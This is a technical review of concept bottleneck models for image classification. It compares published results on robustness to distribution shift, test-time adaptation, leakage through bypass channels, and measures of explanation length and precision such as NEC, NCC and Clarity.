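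Their example of an incomplete set comes from Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and whose test images reverse the backgrounds. One of their bottlenecks used general concepts for nature, colours and textures, but none for parts of a bird. Its accuracy was 97.8% on images with the original pairing and 32.0% on images with the reversed pairing, where guessing would give 50%. The problem did not show in training accuracy, because the background alone was enough to identify the class. The toy model behaves the same way if B's relation to the label reverses instead of disappearing. The total for A and B then has mean 1 − 4 = −3, and accuracy is 9.0%.

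### Adapting the model after deployment

To repair a CBM in use, Choi and colleagues propose CONDA, which needs unlabelled test images and some statistics from training but not the training images themselves. It first gives each test image a provisional label. Two predictors without a bottleneck supply it: a zero-shot classifier, which compares the image with the class names, and a linear probe. CONDA uses whichever of the two is more confident. It then makes three adjustments, one for each kind of failure:

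1. It moves the concept directions so that an image's scores lie close to the typical training scores for its provisional class and far from those of other classes. A penalty keeps the directions near their original positions.
2. It refits the head to the provisional labels, with a penalty that favours sparse weights.
3. It adds a few new concept directions with their own weights. One penalty discourages overlap with the existing concepts, and a bonus rewards directions that a group of test images share strongly.

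The table gives average accuracy on the shifted data, before and after adaptation, for three ways of building the concept set. "Concept bank" means a general list of concepts, "learned" means directions found by optimisation, and "label-free" is the method of Oikarinen and colleagues. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain corrupted versions of small everyday photographs. In the MetaShift test, cats and dogs appear on shelves instead of in their usual surroundings. Camelyon17 has tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

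| Test data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Concept bank | Learned | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6 → 84.4% | 89.8 → 85.1% | 81.2 → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5 → 53.9% | 72.3 → 70.8% | 52.2 → 54.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0 → 60.7% | 45.0 → 61.1% | 46.2 → 62.7% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5 → 93.7% | 90.5 → 93.8% | 83.7 → 93.9% |
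| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7 → 91.2% | 95.0 → 92.5% | 91.8 → 93.2% |

Adaptation raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, by as much as 29 points. In 14 of the 15, the adapted CBM was within 2.5 points of the better of the two predictors that supplied the labels. This suggests that CONDA mostly transfers the predictors' accuracy to the CBM. That would explain why the learned concepts got worse on the three datasets where they were already more accurate than both predictors. Choi and colleagues used only mild corruption on the CIFAR images because stronger corruption made the provisional labels too unreliable.

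On Waterbirds, five concepts were added to the incomplete set, and accuracy stopped improving beyond that number. An automatic naming method matched three of the five to "feathers", "wings" and "beak". So the right few concepts can complete a set without making it large. But the new concepts may not have caused the improvement, because on shifts of this kind, refitting the head alone worked about as well as all three adjustments together, or better. After adaptation, land concepts also counted in favour of "waterbird", so the model had partly learned the reversed correlation and could fail again if the backgrounds changed back.

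### Filling the gap with unnamed information

Some designers instead let unnamed information bypass the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that the bypass can fail too. They tested concept embedding models on noisy photographs and simulated a person correcting the concepts. Even with every concept corrected, accuracy was much lower than on clean photographs. An ordinary CBM with every concept corrected was equally accurate on both, because each correction replaces a score with a fixed value that the head was trained on. In a concept embedding model, information from the noisy image remains in the vectors after correction.

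Their alternative, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed vector plus a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty of the concept's prediction in bits. If the model gives a crest a probability of 50%, H is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At 99%, H is 0.08 and 92% of it remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong baselines on both ordinary and shifted images. The method depends on unfamiliar images making the concept predictions less certain, as noise did in their tests. A new background might not make the crest prediction any less certain, and the image-dependent part would then remain.

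### The case for redundancy

Redundant concepts can protect a model when one of them fails. If A is the only concept and its scorer starts returning pure noise, accuracy falls to 50%. If the model also uses C, accuracy falls only to 76%. With ten such concepts, accuracy drops from 99.9% to 99.8% when one scorer fails.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to spurious features. Suppose that in training camels are brown and stand on sand, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. A model that uses shape and background predicts "cow", and one that uses shape and fur predicts "camel". Averaging their outputs gives "dog", because the two spurious features point to different wrong classes while the shape gives both models some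 evidence for "dog".

In their theory, each feature in effect casts one vote for one of three classes. Stable features always vote correctly. After the shift, a spurious feature keeps its old link to the class with probability 1 − p and otherwise votes at random, so it votes for any given wrong class with probability p/3. With two stable and three spurious features, errors arise in two ways:

- All three spurious features vote for the same wrong class and outvote the stable ones, with probability 2 × (p/3)³ = 2p³/27.
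- Two vote for one wrong class and the remaining one for the other. This ties the vote, and the model loses half of the ties, which adds 6 × (p/3)³ × 1/2 = 3p³/27.

The error is therefore 5p³/27. With twice as many features of each kind, it is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. If p is 0.9, doubling the features cuts the error from 13.5% to 2.7%. (Lin and colleagues give p³/9 for the smaller model, which is too low, but the same way of counting reproduces their formula for the larger one.)

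For n_v stable and n_s spurious features, they show that accuracy after the shift rises with

x = ((1 − p) n_s + n_v) / √n_s

This formula also shows when the argument fails. Doubling both n_v and n_s multiplies x by √2, so accuracy improves. Adding only spurious features lowers x until n_s reaches n_v/(1 − p), and raises it after that. With five stable features and p = 0.9, accuracy falls as spurious features increase from five to 50, then rises, returning to its starting level at 500. If p is 1, as for concept B, extra spurious features never help.

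Experiments with ensembles support the theory. Lin and colleagues made images of digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training but less reliably in testing. Two networks learned to use different patches. At p = 0.7 they were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate, and their combination was 78.6% accurate. At p = 0.9 the combination was less than three percentage points more accurate than the better network. Combining networks hardly helped when there was only one spurious feature, which both networks learned.

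On real photographs, averaging the weights of CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet gave 63.0% accuracy over five shifted test sets, compared with 58.1% and 53.8% for the two models separately. The averaged model correctly classified some images that both models had got wrong. Averaging worked less well when one model was much more confident than the other. Similarly, a single concept with a very large weight can dominate a CBM's total. None of these experiments varied a CBM's vocabulary.

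Extra concepts also need to fail independently to protect against a shift. Five copies of A and five of B, each with its own noise, would bring accuracy after the shift back to 84.1%, the same as A alone. Five copies of A without any B would give 98.7%. But in a list with "sand", "beach", "dunes" and "shoreline", four concepts depend on one background. Suppose that after the shift each photograph shows one of the two training backgrounds at random, and that every copy of B responds to it as strongly as in training. One copy each of A and B then gives 53.9% accuracy, and five copies of each give 50.1%, because the background concepts are now wrong on the same photographs and outweigh the stable ones.

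A short list is safer when the designer knows what is likely to change, such as the surroundings of cats and dogs, and can leave it out. When nobody can tell the stable concepts from the spurious ones, a broad list is safer if it includes enough stable concepts and the others depend on different things in the image. Variety alone isn't enough, as *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found for methods that train models to rely on different features. The success of these methods depended on which unlabelled data they used, and they also needed a built-in preference for the right kind of feature to generalise efficiently.

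## Have smaller concept sets been shown to be more robust?

The evidence is mostly indirect. Several experiments have found that a model with a bottleneck is more robust than one without, but they don't show whether using 20 concepts is more robust than using 200. A direct test would involve building the same kind of CBM at several sizes, choosing the concepts by the same rule each time, and plotting accuracy on shifted data against K or NEC.

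None of the following four studies plots OOD accuracy against K or NEC. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar varied the number of concepts only on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and under shift they compared a bottleneck with a linear probe. Srivastava and colleagues tested one bottleneck against an ordinary network. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, varied the vocabulary but measured how often predictions changed on generated images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested full and reduced concept sets under shift, but did so to compare types of model.

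### A bottleneck against a linear probe

For their first test, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar took 1,700 training photographs of cats and dogs from MetaShift. Most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, with outdoor cats and indoor dogs making up 0, 1, 7 or 13% of the training set. The test photographs had a different mix. They compared a linear probe on CLIP's embedding with a bottleneck of at most 25 concepts, taken from the hand-checked list without background concepts.

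The bottleneck was substantially more accurate, and its lead grew as the exceptions became rarer. The same happened with a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of the linear head.

Part of this lead may have nothing to do with backgrounds, because the probe had to estimate 512 weights per class from 1,700 photographs without a penalty. By the least-squares formula given earlier, that inflates the expected error by 43%, compared with less than 2% for 25 concepts. But the inflation depends on the number of photographs, which stayed the same, so it doesn't explain why the lead grew. The growth suggests that the probe relied on the background more than the bottleneck did.

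It remains unclear whether the bottleneck was less affected because it had few concepts or because none of them named a background. Testing a set of 25 concepts that included backgrounds such as "sofa" and "lawn", and a set of 250 concepts that were all animal features, would separate the two explanations.

The number of concepts may itself affect robustness, because a larger set can capture more of any given direction in the embedding, such as the one that separates indoors from outdoors. In an embedding with 512 entries, 25 random directions capture on average about 5% of the squared length of any given direction, while 250 capture about 49%. Real concept directions aren't random, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

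The second group of tests asked for a choice between two classes, one of which appeared in an unfamiliar setting. There were three such tasks, each with four alternative training sets, which makes 12 tests:

| Task | Settings of the tested class in the four training sets | Test photographs | Candidate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Dogs with cabinets or beds; bags or boxes; benches or bikes; boats or surfboards | Dogs with shelves | 25 |
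| Bus or truck | Trucks with cones or fences; bikes or mirrors; flags or towers; traffic lights or dogs | Trucks with airplanes | 15 |
| Elephant or horse | Horses with dirt or trees; fences or helmets; cars or wagons; statues or carts | Horses in barns | 13 |

The other class kept the same settings in all four training sets. The cats, for example, were always on sofas or beds.

The bottleneck beat the probe in all 12 tests, usually by more than ten percentage points and in the most extreme case by more than 50. The candidate lists differ in length, but the tasks differ too, so comparing rows doesn't show the effect of size. A filter then kept the concepts that lowered the error on held-out training photographs. This kind of filter tends to favour spurious concepts, as the previous section showed, but it was safe here because the lists contained only parts and properties of the animals and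 vehicles, such as "tusks" and "cargo doors".

The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because every test set contains only one of the two classes. A model that always answered "horse" would score 100% on the horses in barns, so a high score can mean either that the model recognises horses in unfamiliar places or that it answers "horse" whenever it is unsure. Adding photographs of elephants in barns would help distinguish between these explanations.

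Before adaptation, the bottlenecks that Choi and colleagues tested did better than the linear probe on MetaShift but worse on Waterbirds.

In the third test, which had a milder shift, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained both models on 750 photographs from CIFAR-10 and tested them on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects, taken from the CINIC-10 dataset. The bottleneck classified 78.8% correctly and the linear probe 70.4%, with error margins of about one percentage point.

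That 8.4-point lead may be mostly due to scarce data. If the probe had no penalty, as in the MetaShift tests, estimating 512 weights from 750 photographs would inflate its expected error by a factor of 3.2, compared with 1.07 for a bottleneck of 50 concepts. Such a probe would also do badly on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but the comparison doesn't include either model's accuracy on those. If the bottleneck led by eight points there too, the shift would have hurt both models equally, and the bottleneck would be better fitted but no more robust.

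### X-rays and skin lesions

Some of the largest reported gains are in medicine. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnoBo, a concept bottleneck for medical images. The paper's main results again compare a bottleneck with models that have none.

They built ten training sets, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions, in which a medically irrelevant fact predicts the diagnosis. In one X-ray set, the positive images come from patients of one sex and the negative images from the other. The test set reverses the pairing, so a model that relies only on the patient's sex gets every test image wrong. The other X-ray sets likewise use age, race, body position and the source of the images. The skin sets use sex, age, skin colour, the part of the body and the hospital. On average, the performance of the models they tested fell by more than 63% when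 the pairing was reversed.

KnoBo is built in three steps:

1. A search system retrieves medical documents about the diagnosis, and a language model turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each new concept becomes a search query for more documents, until the list reaches a length set in advance.
2. A language model reads the written reports that accompany a separate collection of images and marks which concepts each report implies. A simple classifier for each concept then learns to predict these marks from the image's embedding.
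3. A linear head learns the diagnosis from the concept scores. A penalty discourages weights whose sign contradicts medical knowledge, again as judged by a language model.

KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned vision transformers on the reversed test sets by 41.8% on the X-rays and 22.9% on the skin lesions, with little loss when the pairing stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also compared five sources of medical knowledge and found that PubMed, a database of medical research, gave the most varied concepts and the best predictions.

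The penalty in the third step has a consequence for the number of concepts. If w is the weight between a concept and a class, and s is the expected sign, +1 or −1, the penalty is the average over all weights of

|tanh(w) − s|

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For an expected sign of +1, a weight of 2 costs 0.04, a weight of 0 costs 1, and a weight of −2 costs 1.96. Ignoring a concept is therefore expensive, and the head should end up giving nearly every concept a weight for every class. NEC is then about equal to K. Whatever made KnoBo robust, it was probably not a sparse head.

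The other differences between KnoBo and the fine-tuned networks are better explanations. The concept classifiers learned from a separate collection of images, so the misleading pairing in the training set couldn't affect the concept scores. Only the head was trained on that pairing, and the penalty on signs limited what the head could learn from it. A fine-tuned network can adjust all its layers to detect the patient's sex if sex predicts the label.

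Yang and colleagues attribute the result to medical knowledge that ordinary networks lack. As evidence, they fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of untrained networks. On everyday photographs, features from an untrained vision transformer were 14.7% better than raw pixels, but on X-rays and skin lesions, raw pixels did better. The architecture seems to suit everyday photographs but not medical images, and the concepts supply some of the missing guidance. This explanation concerns which concepts a model uses, and it could hold for a long list as well as a short one.

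### The same score on Waterbirds

Srivastava and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether adding a bottleneck with their method, VLG-CBM, makes a network less robust. They compared a bottleneck with an NEC of 5 to the standard network it was built on. On ordinary CUB photographs, the bottleneck was 75.79% accurate and the standard network 76.70%. On Waterbirds, whose birds come from CUB, both were 69.83% accurate.

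So the bottleneck neither helped nor hurt in this test. That is unsurprising, since both models use the same ResNet embedding. If a new background distorts the embedding, it also distorts the concept scores computed from it. The test also can't show whether an NEC of 5 is better or worse than an NEC of 30, because it used only one value, and the results have no error bars.

It is also unclear how hard the test was, because the description omits the task. If the models only had to tell water birds from land birds, as is usual, 69.83% is a poor score. But the comparison uses the network trained to recognise 200 species, so the models may have had to name the species. In that case, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for the bottleneck and 6.9 for the standard network when the backgrounds changed.

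### 18, 27 and 36 concepts

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the vocabulary while keeping the classes, the backbone and the training method fixed. They started with the 18 annotated attributes of RIVAL-10, added 18 relevant concepts generated by a language model, and tested vocabularies of 18, 27 and 36 concepts.

Their images came from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. They added a layer in the middle of it that represents the picture as a list of concepts, each either present or absent. One trial works as follows:

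1. The generator starts from a set of random numbers and computes the concept list for a picture.
2. The researchers pick some of the concepts at random and swap "present" and "absent" for each. They call this a semantic perturbation.
3. The rest of the generator turns the original list and the altered list into two images.
4. A standard classifier and a CBM with the same ResNet-50 backbone label both images. If a model's label changes, that counts as a flip.

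Geometric perturbations, which add noise to the initial random numbers, almost never changed either model's prediction on this dataset, so they can't show which vocabulary is more robust.

The table shows the results for the largest semantic perturbation, which swaps ten concepts. It also gives the certified number of swaps, where higher is better. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 versions of each image, swapping each concept with 20% probability, and took the most common label. They then calculated how many further swaps were guaranteed to leave that label unchanged, even if chosen in the worst possible way.

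| Concepts | Flips, standard classifier | Flips, CBM | Certified swaps, standard classifier | Certified swaps, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% ± 0.52 | 5.74% ± 0.52 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| 27 | 9.42% ± 0.99 | 9.29% ± 0.88 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 36 | 2.65% ± 0.18 | 3.11% ± 0.19 | 2.15 | 2.20 |

With 27 concepts, the CBM's predictions flipped 0.13 points less often than the standard classifier's, a difference far smaller than the error bars. With 36, they flipped 0.46 points more often, a difference more than twice either error bar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the swapped concepts in the 27-concept version were redundant or barely used by the head, while the extra concepts in the 36-concept version were more correlated or less evenly useful. They didn't test this explanation.

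The standard classifier uses no concepts, yet its flip rate also rises from 5.79% to 9.42% and then drops to 2.65%. The vocabulary must therefore have changed the perturbation itself, so these results don't show that 36 concepts are the most robust. One reason the perturbation changed is that ten swaps alter more than half of an 18-concept list but little more than a quarter of a 36-concept list. That can't be the only reason, since the rate was highest for the middle-sized vocabulary. The concepts in each version probably also control different parts of the picture.

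Comparing the two models within each row avoids this problem, but they are nearly equal in every row, by both flip rate and certified swaps. The vocabularies rank differently by certified swaps than by flip rate, with 18 concepts the most robust by certified swaps. Any effect of vocabulary size on the CBM alone is small and has no consistent direction.

The choice of classes mattered much more. When Zhang and colleagues added five classes similar to the original ten and kept the same 18 concepts, ten swaps flipped the standard classifier's predictions 20.9% of the time, up from about 6%. On CUB, with 15 concepts and many similar species, a single swap flipped 42.7% of the standard classifier's predictions and 45.0% of the CBM's.

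Semantic perturbations also differ from natural distribution shifts, which tend to change related things together. When a dog moves from a park to a living room, the grass, sky and light all change, while the dog's ears and tail stay the same. Random swaps are as likely to alter the dog as its surroundings, and they can produce combinations that never occur, such as a truck with wings.

The flip rate also doesn't measure accuracy, which is what matters when a model is used on new data. If the swaps remove a bird's wings and beak, a good classifier might be right to change its answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both images counts as stable.

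The image selection also makes the test easier. Zhang and colleagues kept only generated images that both models had labelled the same way before the perturbation, which probably removed many difficult ones. Most importantly, they did not build a spurious concept into the training data and then break its link to the label in the test, so the experiment leaves out the main reason to expect a larger vocabulary to do harm. They acknowledge that results may differ for real images.

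### When people correct the concepts

A CBM can also be robust in the sense that a person can repair its predictions by correcting the concept scores. This matters most under distribution shift, when more of the scores are wrong. But unnamed information that bypasses the concepts can make these corrections less effective (see the previous section), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

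Suppose the corrected concepts put the right species four points ahead of its nearest rival, and the bypass usually adds one point. If noise in the photograph makes the bypass subtract six points instead, the model picks the rival by two points. The person can't fix this error because they have already corrected every concept.

The table shows the size of the effect on CUB when the shift is speckled noise. Two of the models were post-hoc CBMs, which convert a trained network into a CBM. One of these also had a residual, an extra predictor that uses the embedding to make up for what the concepts miss.

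| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 70.97% | 97.98% | 14.43% | 97.98% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.00% | 83.51% | 3.76% | 83.81% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.84% | 88.13% | 4.26% | 50.30% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they differ mainly in the residual. The residual slightly raises accuracy on clean photographs, with or without corrections, but lowers it by more than 33 points on noisy ones once every concept is correct.

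Correcting only some groups of related concepts shows the same pattern. With 40% of the groups corrected, the ordinary CBM identified 77.55% of the noisy photographs, a higher share than it identified of clean photographs without corrections. The post-hoc CBM with a residual reached only 18.73%.

These results matter when choosing the number of concepts because a short list makes a bypass more attractive. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated their tests with a random quarter of the CUB concepts. On clean photographs without corrections, the ordinary CBM's accuracy fell from 70.97% to 56.46%, while that of a concept embedding model, which has a bypass, fell only from 76.67% to 74.42%. The advantage of the bypass grew from 6 points to 18. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animals, they kept a tenth of the 85 concepts, and the advantage grew from 4 points to 14. A designer who shortens the list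 and adds a bypass to recover the accuracy may not notice the drawback until the data change.

Their own model, MixCEM, which weakens the bypass when the concept predictions are uncertain, reduces this drawback. On the reduced animal dataset with noise, it was up to 48 points more accurate than the concept embedding model after corrections. Without corrections, it is still fragile. When 5% of the pixels in the CUB photographs were corrupted, MixCEM with the reduced concept set identified 29.69% of the birds, compared with 24.08% for the concept embedding model. Both had scored about 74% on clean photographs.

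The reduced sets also allow a rough comparison of two set sizes when the background changes. On TravelingBirds, with the full concept set and no corrections, the ordinary CBM was more accurate than MixCEM. With the reduced set, MixCEM was more accurate than all the other models. The CBM's strict bottleneck was therefore more robust only when it had enough concepts to identify the birds. These results don't show how a well-chosen small set would perform, because the reduced sets were random samples and may have left out some of the most useful concepts.

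## How concise is an explanation, and how many concepts can people use?

People can correct only the concepts they look at, so the length of an explanation matters when someone has to check it. Vocabulary size overstates that length, because nobody reads every concept for one photograph. NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class, is closer to what a reader sees, but it describes the classifier head rather than any particular decision.

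### NEC and NCC on the same head

A model with a low NEC can still use many concepts overall, because different classes can use different ones. De Santis and colleagues limited NEC to 5 in M-CBM, their model built from the features of a trained network. On CUB, 253 of the 278 concepts still had a nonzero weight for at least one of the 200 species.

The same limit is much tighter when there are few classes. On ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven diagnostic categories, it allows at most 35 concepts, and M-CBM kept 29 of its 73.

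The number of contributing concepts (NCC) avoids this cap by counting contributions instead of weights. For one image and one class, let u_k be the absolute value of concept k's score times its weight, and sort these contributions so that u₍₁₎ is the largest. Then

NCC = the average, over images and classes, of the smallest m with u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₘ₎ ≥ τ (u₁ + … + u_K)

The coverage τ is the required share of the total, 0.95 in the experiments below. Taking absolute values prevents large positive and negative contributions from cancelling out and appearing unimportant.

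The next table illustrates their pineapple example with the weights of a small head for two fruits and the concept scores for a whole pineapple and a plate of pineapple slices.

| Concept | Weight for pineapple | Weight for coconut | Score, whole fruit | Score, slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leafy crown | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Patterned rind | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Yellow flesh | 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
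| Ring shape | 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Brown husk | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| White flesh | 0 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The head has four nonzero weights for pineapple and two for coconut, so NEC is 6/2 = 3. For the whole fruit, the crown and the rind contribute 5.70 of pineapple's 5.82, or 98%, so pineapple's count is two. For the slices, its count is also two, but from the other two concepts. Coconut's count is two in both cases, because neither of its concepts alone reaches 95% of coconut's tiny total. All four counts are two, so NCC is 2.

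To limit explanations to two concepts using NEC, a designer would have to delete two of the six weights. The pineapple class might be left with one concept for the whole fruit and one for the slices, and a single wrong score could then make the prediction wrong. With an NCC limit of 2, the designer can leave the head unchanged.

With τ = 1, every nonzero contribution counts, so NCC in this example rises to 3, the same as NEC. De Santis and colleagues prove that the two are equal at τ = 1 if no concept score is exactly zero.

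A weakness of NCC is that the coconut counts affect the average as much as the pineapple counts do, although coconut was never a serious candidate. On CUB, 199 of the 200 counts for each photograph are for species the model didn't predict, so an NCC of 5 doesn't guarantee a five-concept explanation for the species it did predict. De Santis and colleagues mention averaging over the predicted class alone, which is closer to what a user reads.

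In M-CBM, switching from an NEC of 5 to an NCC of 5 had these effects:

| Dataset | Classes | Vocabulary size (K) | Concepts in use, NEC 5 | Concepts in use, NCC 5 | Accuracy, NEC 5 | Accuracy, NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 278 | 253 | 271 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ISIC2018 | 7 | 73 | 29 | 47 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,648 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

Covering 95% of a total takes fewer concepts than covering all of it, so an NCC of 5 is the looser limit and should produce some gain on every dataset. But the gain is about three times as large on ISIC2018 as on the other two, which fits the argument about few classes.

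### Models compared at the same NCC

De Santis and colleagues then compared M-CBM with three other methods at equal NCC: the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, DN-CBM, and a variant of VLG-CBM described below. DN-CBM uses features from a sparse autoencoder on CLIP as its concepts and names each after the closest word. "Average" in the table is the mean accuracy over NCC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

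| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ISIC2018, NCC 5 | ISIC2018, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 71.09% | 61.44% | 67.55% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM (larger CLIP) | 48.12% | 66.19% | 43.92% | 56.08% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| VLG-CBM variant | 69.12% | 72.25% | 64.55% | 72.61% | not run | not run |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.75% | 75.51% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
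| Network without a bottleneck | 76.67% | | 79.37% | | 76.15% | |

The allowed length changes the comparison considerably. On CUB the label-free CBM is 15.6 points behind M-CBM at an NCC of 5 but only 3.1 points behind on average. On ImageNet the label-free CBM beats DN-CBM at an NCC of 5 and loses to it on average. A paper that reports accuracy at one unstated length could put either first. (DN-CBM also works only with CLIP, so part of its deficit may come from the backbone.)

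A short explanation can make a mistake easy to trace. In one ISIC2018 photograph, M-CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and misdiagnosed a basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Four or five concepts explained most of the decision, and setting the wrongly detected concept to zero gave the right diagnosis.

But a model's short explanations can also be meaningless. De Santis and colleagues retrained VLG-CBM on CUB after replacing every concept name with a phrase like "bird pizza". At an NCC of about 1.5, the retrained model came close to the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck, as it did with real names. This happens because of the labelling shortcut described earlier, in which the object detector looks for each concept only in photographs of that concept's own species.

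Their variant of VLG-CBM removes this shortcut by searching every photograph for every concept, which would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet. The variant's accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names, and was only slightly higher with real names at low NCC. For M-CBM, accuracy was clearly higher with real names than with random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference largely disappeared from about 10 upwards. A small NCC therefore limits leakage only if the concept labels don't already reveal the class.

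### Why showing the top five isn't enough

Many interfaces shorten an explanation by listing only the five largest contributions, however many terms the full sum has. To test how much such a list can leave out, Srivastava and colleagues kept the five weights of largest magnitude for each species in CUB, set the others to zero without retraining, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Limit on NEC | Decisions changed |
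|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | none | 49.21% |
| LaBo | none | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | none | 98.34% |

For LM4CV (Yan and colleagues) and LaBo, the five strongest weights per species determine only a small minority of the decisions.

One photograph that Srivastava and colleagues show for several models illustrates three ways in which this happens:

- LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each, while all its other concepts together contributed 41.25. The listed concepts made up about 0.2% of the total.
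- Four of LM4CV's top five contributed between 89 and 101 each, but the concepts outside the list added up to −171.5. A reader of the list would see strong support and miss the even stronger opposition.
- The label-free CBM's top five made up 63% of its total, which leaves enough outside the list to change a close decision.

VLG-CBM's figure of 0.12%, about seven of the 5,790 test photographs, is an almost automatic result of its training, which had already left most species with about five nonzero weights, so there was little to delete. The test shows the effect of limiting NEC, but it doesn't show that VLG-CBM's concepts are better than the others.

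Any of these heads could meet the same limit. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the other methods an NEC of 5, concepts outside the top five contributed little or nothing in those methods' examples. But the limit lowers accuracy. With a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, the label-free CBM scored 53.51% at an NEC of 5, compared with an average of 69.11% over NEC values from 5 to 30.

The test also deletes weights for a whole class, whereas a user normally sees the largest contributions for one photograph. In the fruit example, keeping the two largest weights for pineapple could delete both concepts that identify the slices, while a list made for each photograph would show them. A more direct way to check a per-image list is to add up the contributions it omits. De Santis and colleagues print this total under their examples. For a photograph of a bridegroom, M-CBM's five listed concepts contributed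 9.48, and the remaining 2,643 together added 0.26. This total can be small even when individual omitted contributions are large, because positive and negative contributions cancel, which is why NCC uses absolute values.

### Short explanations with the wrong concepts

A sparse explanation can be complete and still include concepts that aren't in the picture. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) measured this with concept precision, the share of a photograph's active concepts that human annotators also marked as present. If a model activates ten concepts for a photograph and the annotators marked four of them, its precision is 40%. Precision doesn't penalise a short description for leaving concepts out.

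They combined precision P with classification accuracy A and sparsity S, which is the share of concepts switched off for an image. Their measure, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

The lowest value has the most influence on a harmonic mean. With S = 0.956, P = 0.182 and A = 0.764, Clarity is 0.38, while the ordinary average is 0.63.

Panousis and Marcos tested the measure on CUB, using all 312 attributes as concepts. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP, and others from a predictor trained on the annotators' labels. Each model then learned which concepts to switch on for each photograph. The table shows two methods of learning this, and the stricter one left far fewer concepts active. The counts of active concepts are calculated from the reported sparsity.

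| Source of scores | Selection | Active concepts per image | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | strict | 14 | 76.4% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | strict | 11 | 77.5% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| CLIP | loose | 51 | 83.2% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| Trained predictor | loose | 49 | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.56 |

The first two models are almost equally accurate and sparse, but the second identifies the right concepts three times as often. The most accurate of the four has the lowest precision. Panousis and Marcos call this a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability, since a model can gain accuracy by using concepts that help separate the classes, even when those concepts are absent.

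A concept picked at random would be right about one time in ten, judging by two example birds in Panousis and Marcos, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. CLIP's precision of 18.2% is less than twice that. Two other sparse methods did about as well as chance, with precisions of 10.9% and 10.0%, and the label-free CBM reached 16.9%. Panousis and Marcos concede that some of these methods were designed for large generated vocabularies rather than for a fixed list of annotated attributes. The annotations are also noisy, so even a method that identified every attribute correctly would score below 100%.

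The more common measure, the share of all concept labels that a model gets right, can be high even when precision is low. One CLIP-based model with a precision of 18.1% got 88.2% of the labels right. A model that marked every concept as absent would do about as well, because roughly 90% of the labels are "absent".

Poor precision is less surprising given how hard the concepts are to learn. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on a standard network's features to recognise CUB's concepts, and compared their performance with that of the model being explained at recognising species. They scored both by how well the right photographs ranked above the others, with an adjustment for rarity. The median score was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species they are supposed to explain.

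Clarity also has limits. Its formula gives 0.71 for a standard CBM's reported figures (61.69% accuracy, 93.59% sparsity and 65.31% precision), although the paper lists 0.63. At 0.71, the CBM would almost tie with the best model, which scores 0.72, despite being 16 percentage points less accurate. Whether that near-tie is fair depends on how the model will be used, which a single score can't account for.

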